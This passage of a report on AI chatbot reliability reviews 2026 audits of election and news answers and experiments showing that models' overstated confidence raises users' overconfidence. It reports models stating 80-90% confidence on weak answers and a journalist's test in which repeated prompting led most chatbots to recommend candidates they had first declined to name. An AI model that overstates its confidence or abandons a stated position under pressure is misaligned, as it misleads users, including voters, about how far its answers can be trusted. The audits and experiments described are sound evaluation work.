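The two figures separated right from wrong answers fairly well, but each was off by about 17 or 18 points. After training, the model was better at identifying its mistakes, but its accuracy was 7.5 points lower.

The confidence targets in Cacioli's experiment were based on counting the model's correct answers, which requires an answer key, although Cacioli describes them as coming from the model's own range of answers and not from an outside source of truth. Using the key also explains why the count predicted correctness almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999). Agreement between answers needs no key, but it is a weaker guide because a model can repeat the same mistake. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can learn to state useful confidence from marked examples, not that it can do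 so from its own consistency alone.

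## Audits of public chatbots and experiments on their users

Most chatbot users see only the reply, and few ask exam questions. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults reported using chatbots. About 42% of those users said they use them to search for information. Auditors therefore ask public chatbots ordinary questions about voting or the news and check the replies. Other researchers run experiments to measure how a model's answers affect readers.

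### Voting questions before the 2026 midterms

Before the November 2026 midterm elections, the American nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) commissioned an audit of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two AI search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's top autocomplete searches (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). The questions covered candidates and voting rules in 63 close races. By late October the researchers had collected 151,872 answers with about ten citations each, so the products were relying heavily on web pages.

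In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics contained an outdated or inaccurate fact, and 5.9% of the answers contained a mistake that could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude, for instance, gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of McQue's report for the American broadcaster NPR.

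Error rates varied widely among the seven products, so the overall figure of 13.9% does not describe any one of them well. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information in one in three answers, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. If all seven answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged only about 7%.

Anthropic replied that IFPG had collected some answers through an API, the interface for programmers, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG said it had compared Claude's API and web answers internally and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. Gardner does not give the size of the October sample or say who or what marked it, so the rates for individual products are hard to assess. IFPG planned to publish its full methodology in a final report after the election.

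An audit of single answers can also miss what happens later in a conversation. McQue asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York, posing as three different voters. All five declined at first. After two or three more prompts, some saying that the user was in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini gave a list of candidates to the liberal and the conservative voter. OpenAI objected that the test was designed to produce a particular response and did not represent ordinary use.

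de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, document their methods more fully. Working for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organization, they tested six models in June 2026 with web search switched on. They asked 15 ordinary questions and five leading ones about each of ten states, in English and Spanish, always in a new conversation. For the ordinary questions, the researchers first wrote complete reference answers from official sources. A language model flagged possible mistakes in the responses, and seven analysts then marked them by hand.

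In English, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the ordinary questions and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to 84%. The other four models, from Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta, scored between 61% and 66%. Each model answered 150 of these questions once, so a score near 64% has a 95% margin of error of about eight points. That is precise enough to separate the top two models from the rest, but not to rank the other four.

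Across all models, 29% of the English answers fell short, with 6% outdated, 6% otherwise inaccurate and 16% incomplete or unclear (figures are rounded). The researchers count only the outdated and inaccurate answers, 12% in all, as potentially misleading in a way that could affect someone's ability to vote. But their marking guide defines an incomplete answer as one that could lead to a rejected ballot, a missed deadline or a voter being turned away. By that definition, closer to 29% of the answers were potentially harmful.

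In Spanish, 55% of answers were accurate and complete, compared with 71% in English. IFPG found that 32% of its Spanish voting questions got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

The leading questions contained false or misleading claims on subjects such as voting by noncitizens and tampering with voting machines. No model endorsed such claims in more than 4% of its English replies, though Meta's Muse Spark avoided taking a clear position in 22%. The results were probably better partly because journalists and officials have publicly refuted the best-known election rumors many times, while a local rule may appear on one official page and change before the next election. A language model graded these replies, and analysts checked 5% of them.

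These rates are probably higher than the national average because de la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or controversies. They also queried five of the six models through an API, so Anthropic's objection to the IFPG audit applies here too.

### Questions about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC organized a similar audit of news answers. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes how 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They asked common questions about current affairs, such as "What is the Ukraine minerals deal?" (an example from the German broadcaster DW). Their journalists evaluated more than 3,000 responses in June and July 2025.

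According to a press release from the EBU (2025), 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Attributions were missing, misleading or incorrect in 31% of answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information. All four assistants can search the web, but this did not prevent these errors, and it made it possible to misreport a source.

Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing. The other three assistants averaged about 35%, assuming each assistant gave the same number of answers. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, 72% of Gemini's responses had a significant sourcing problem, compared with less than 25% for each of the others. A true answer can still have a sourcing problem, for example if it attributes a correct fact to the wrong broadcaster.

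The share of the assistants' answers with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study, published in February 2025, to 37% in the newer one. The 37% figure must cover only the BBC's part of the newer study, since the rate across all the broadcasters was 45%.

The journalists knew the subjects well, but their employers had an interest in the outcome. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports an EBU representative's complaint that AI companies were "inserting themselves between newsrooms and audiences". The evidence would have been stronger if the reviewers had not known which assistant had written an answer or whose organization it cited.

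The EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, although the companies had replaced the models behind all these assistants by then. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a smaller experiment from August 2026, done with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. It tested only false stories spread by foreign states. Chatbots mostly rejected these stories and showed users fewer uncritical repetitions of them than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the ordinary results. Most audits don't compare chatbots with ordinary search, so they can't show whether a user would have been better informed without the chatbot.

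### Why audit rates differ from exam scores

Two more audits of election answers in 2026 found much higher error rates. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a study by the company Forum AI, which asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources.

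In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (The Washington Post, 2026), Schaul and Duncan had six chatbots list the races and candidates for addresses in every US county. The chatbots failed to name the address's congressional district 48% of the time. ChatGPT included a Missouri Senate race that did not exist. Many of the errors came from websites that the chatbots found through web search and that appeared to contain AI-written text.

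Much of the variation comes from what the auditors counted:

| Audit | What counted as a fault | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| IFPG, all questions | A clear factual error | 5.1% |
| IFPG, all questions | A clear error or a misleading claim | 10.9% |
| IFPG, voting logistics | An outdated or inaccurate fact | 13.9% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | An outdated or inaccurate answer | 12% |
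| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | The same, or an incomplete or unclear answer | 29% |
| Forum AI, elections | At least one factual error | 36% |
| Forum AI, elections | A failure of accuracy, bias or sources | 90% |
| EBU and BBC, news | A major problem of accuracy | 20% |
| EBU and BBC, news | A significant problem of any kind | 45% |
| EBU and BBC, news | Any problem, including minor ones | 81% |

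The length of the answers also matters. Suppose a reply states n facts, and each has an independent chance e of being wrong. Then

share of replies with at least one error = 1 − (1 − e)^n

If 2% of a chatbot's facts are wrong, 33% of its replies with 20 facts contain at least one error. A voter guide that lists dozens of candidates can therefore easily contain a mistake even if the chatbot is right about almost every candidate.

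Subtracting an audit's error rate from 100% does not give a figure comparable with an exam score. Auditors mark the whole reply, whereas Humanity's Last Exam counts only a short final answer. That exam also consists of questions that models failed, rather than questions that many people ask, as in IFPG. Audits test the whole product, including its search results, but AA-Omniscience allows no web search. The correct answer to an audit question can also change overnight, for example when a court suspends an election law.

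The published error rates do not measure overconfidence either, because they include no confidence figures. The EBU and BBC's companion guide for the news study lists an over-confident tone as a fault, but this is a reviewer's impression rather than a probability.

### Effects on readers' accuracy and confidence

A wrong answer does less harm if the reader doubts it. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how a model's answer changes people's own answers and their confidence in them. They used yes/no reasoning problems generated by a computer program, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training.

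The researchers first recruited people through Prolific, a website for research participants, and gave each person ten problems to solve without help. The participants answered 66% of the problems correctly and put their chance of being right at 70% on average, so they were overconfident by about 4 percentage points. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were about as accurate as the participants, and OpenAI's o1 was slightly more accurate, but all three models were far more overconfident.

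In a second experiment, participants answered each question, stated their confidence and could then revise both. Before revising, one group saw an answer from one of those three models, another saw the model's answer and its stated confidence, and a control group saw neither. Sun and colleagues also looked separately at cases in which a participant's initial confidence was below the median. The table shows the effects in percentage points.

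| Participants and what they saw | Change in accuracy | Change in overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, answer only | +5.6 to +7 | +4.2 |
| Everyone, answer and confidence | +5.6 to +7 | +7.6 |
| Initially less confident, answer only | +8.6 | +7.0 |
| Initially less confident, answer and confidence | +11.9 | +14.1 |

The help made participants more accurate, but their confidence rose more than their accuracy. Their overconfidence started at about 4 points, roughly doubled when they saw the model's answer, and nearly tripled when they also saw the model's confidence. When participants started with above-median confidence, neither their accuracy nor their overconfidence changed noticeably.

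Participants' uncertainty was almost uncorrelated with the models' uncertainty (correlation 0.082), which helps explain the gain in accuracy. When participants were unsure, the model was usually as reliable as on other questions, so its answer was often better than theirs.

Whether the extra confidence does harm depends on what people do with the answer. Suppose someone invests an amount x in acting on an answer that has probability p of being right. The investment returns p × x on average and costs x² / 2, so the best choice is x = p. A person who believes the probability is q invests q instead, and then

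expected gain = p² / 2 − (q − p)² / 2

The second term is the penalty for misjudging the answer. With 66% accuracy and 70% confidence, the expected gain is 0.217. If a model's help raises accuracy to 73% and confidence to 84.6%, the gain rises to 0.260, so the help is worth having despite the overconfidence. But if the help raises confidence to 80% and leaves accuracy at 66%, the gain falls to 0.208. Sun and colleagues show that under other assumptions about penalties, overconfidence can outweigh even a real improvement in accuracy.

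Participants in the previous experiment saw a ready-made answer and could not ask the model anything. Two preregistered studies, with 246 and 452 participants, let people use a language model while they solved logic problems in the style of the American law school admission test. According to the summary in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), people with the model in the first study scored about 3 points above a normative baseline but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. They guessed that they had about 17 of the 20 questions right when they had about 13.

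The baseline participants were not randomly assigned and may have differed in ability or motivation, so the comparison with them is weaker evidence of improvement than a randomized one would be. The gap between people's guessed and actual scores doesn't depend on the baseline, but it doesn't show how much of the overestimate the model caused, since people can overrate themselves without one. Sun and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of cause and effect because it had a control group.

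### Explanations, confidence figures and hedged wording

The models in Sun and colleagues' experiment gave no reasons for their answers, but public chatbots usually do. Steyvers and colleagues found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that longer explanations raise readers' confidence even when the answers are no more accurate. A detailed reply can therefore mislead readers about its reliability even without any claim about confidence.

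Steyvers and colleagues also varied how much doubt the explanations expressed. When the wording was more doubtful for answers to which the model had assigned a lower probability, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their average confidence was closer to the model's actual accuracy.

This seems to conflict with Sun and colleagues' finding that showing a model's confidence made people more overconfident. The results probably differ because the studies used different confidence signals. Steyvers and colleagues based the wording on token probabilities, which can separate right from wrong answers fairly well. Sun and colleagues showed the percentages the models stated, which were much too high. Even the answers they classed as low-confidence had figures of 80% to 90%, and a reader who is 70% sure will take 85% as reassurance.

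Those low-confidence answers did not improve participants' accuracy, but they still increased overconfidence. Answers with stated confidence above 90% improved accuracy. The models' percentages were therefore useful, but participants would have needed to know that 85% was a poor score for these models. A developer could help by converting each percentage into the share of past answers at that confidence level that were right, as Grimbly did for token probabilities in African languages.

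Hedging also has a cost, because some of the answers that a model hedges are right. Let r be the share of hedged answers that are right, and let u be the reader's accuracy on the same questions without the model. If a hedge makes readers ignore the answer, then

change in accuracy = u − r

Suppose 60% of a model's hedged answers are right and readers would get 50% of those questions right by themselves. Readers who ignore the hedged answers and rely on their own knowledge would get 10 fewer questions right in every 100 than if they had accepted them. If they could get 75% right by checking an official website, they would get 15 more right than by accepting the hedged answers.

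A general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" doesn't help readers decide which answers to doubt. If it led them to ignore every answer, the least confident people in Sun and colleagues' experiment would lose the most, since seeing the model's answer had raised their accuracy by 8.6 points. A specific hedge can avoid much of this loss. For example, a chatbot answering a question about voter registration could state the procedure plainly, express doubt only about the deadline, and link to the state's election office.
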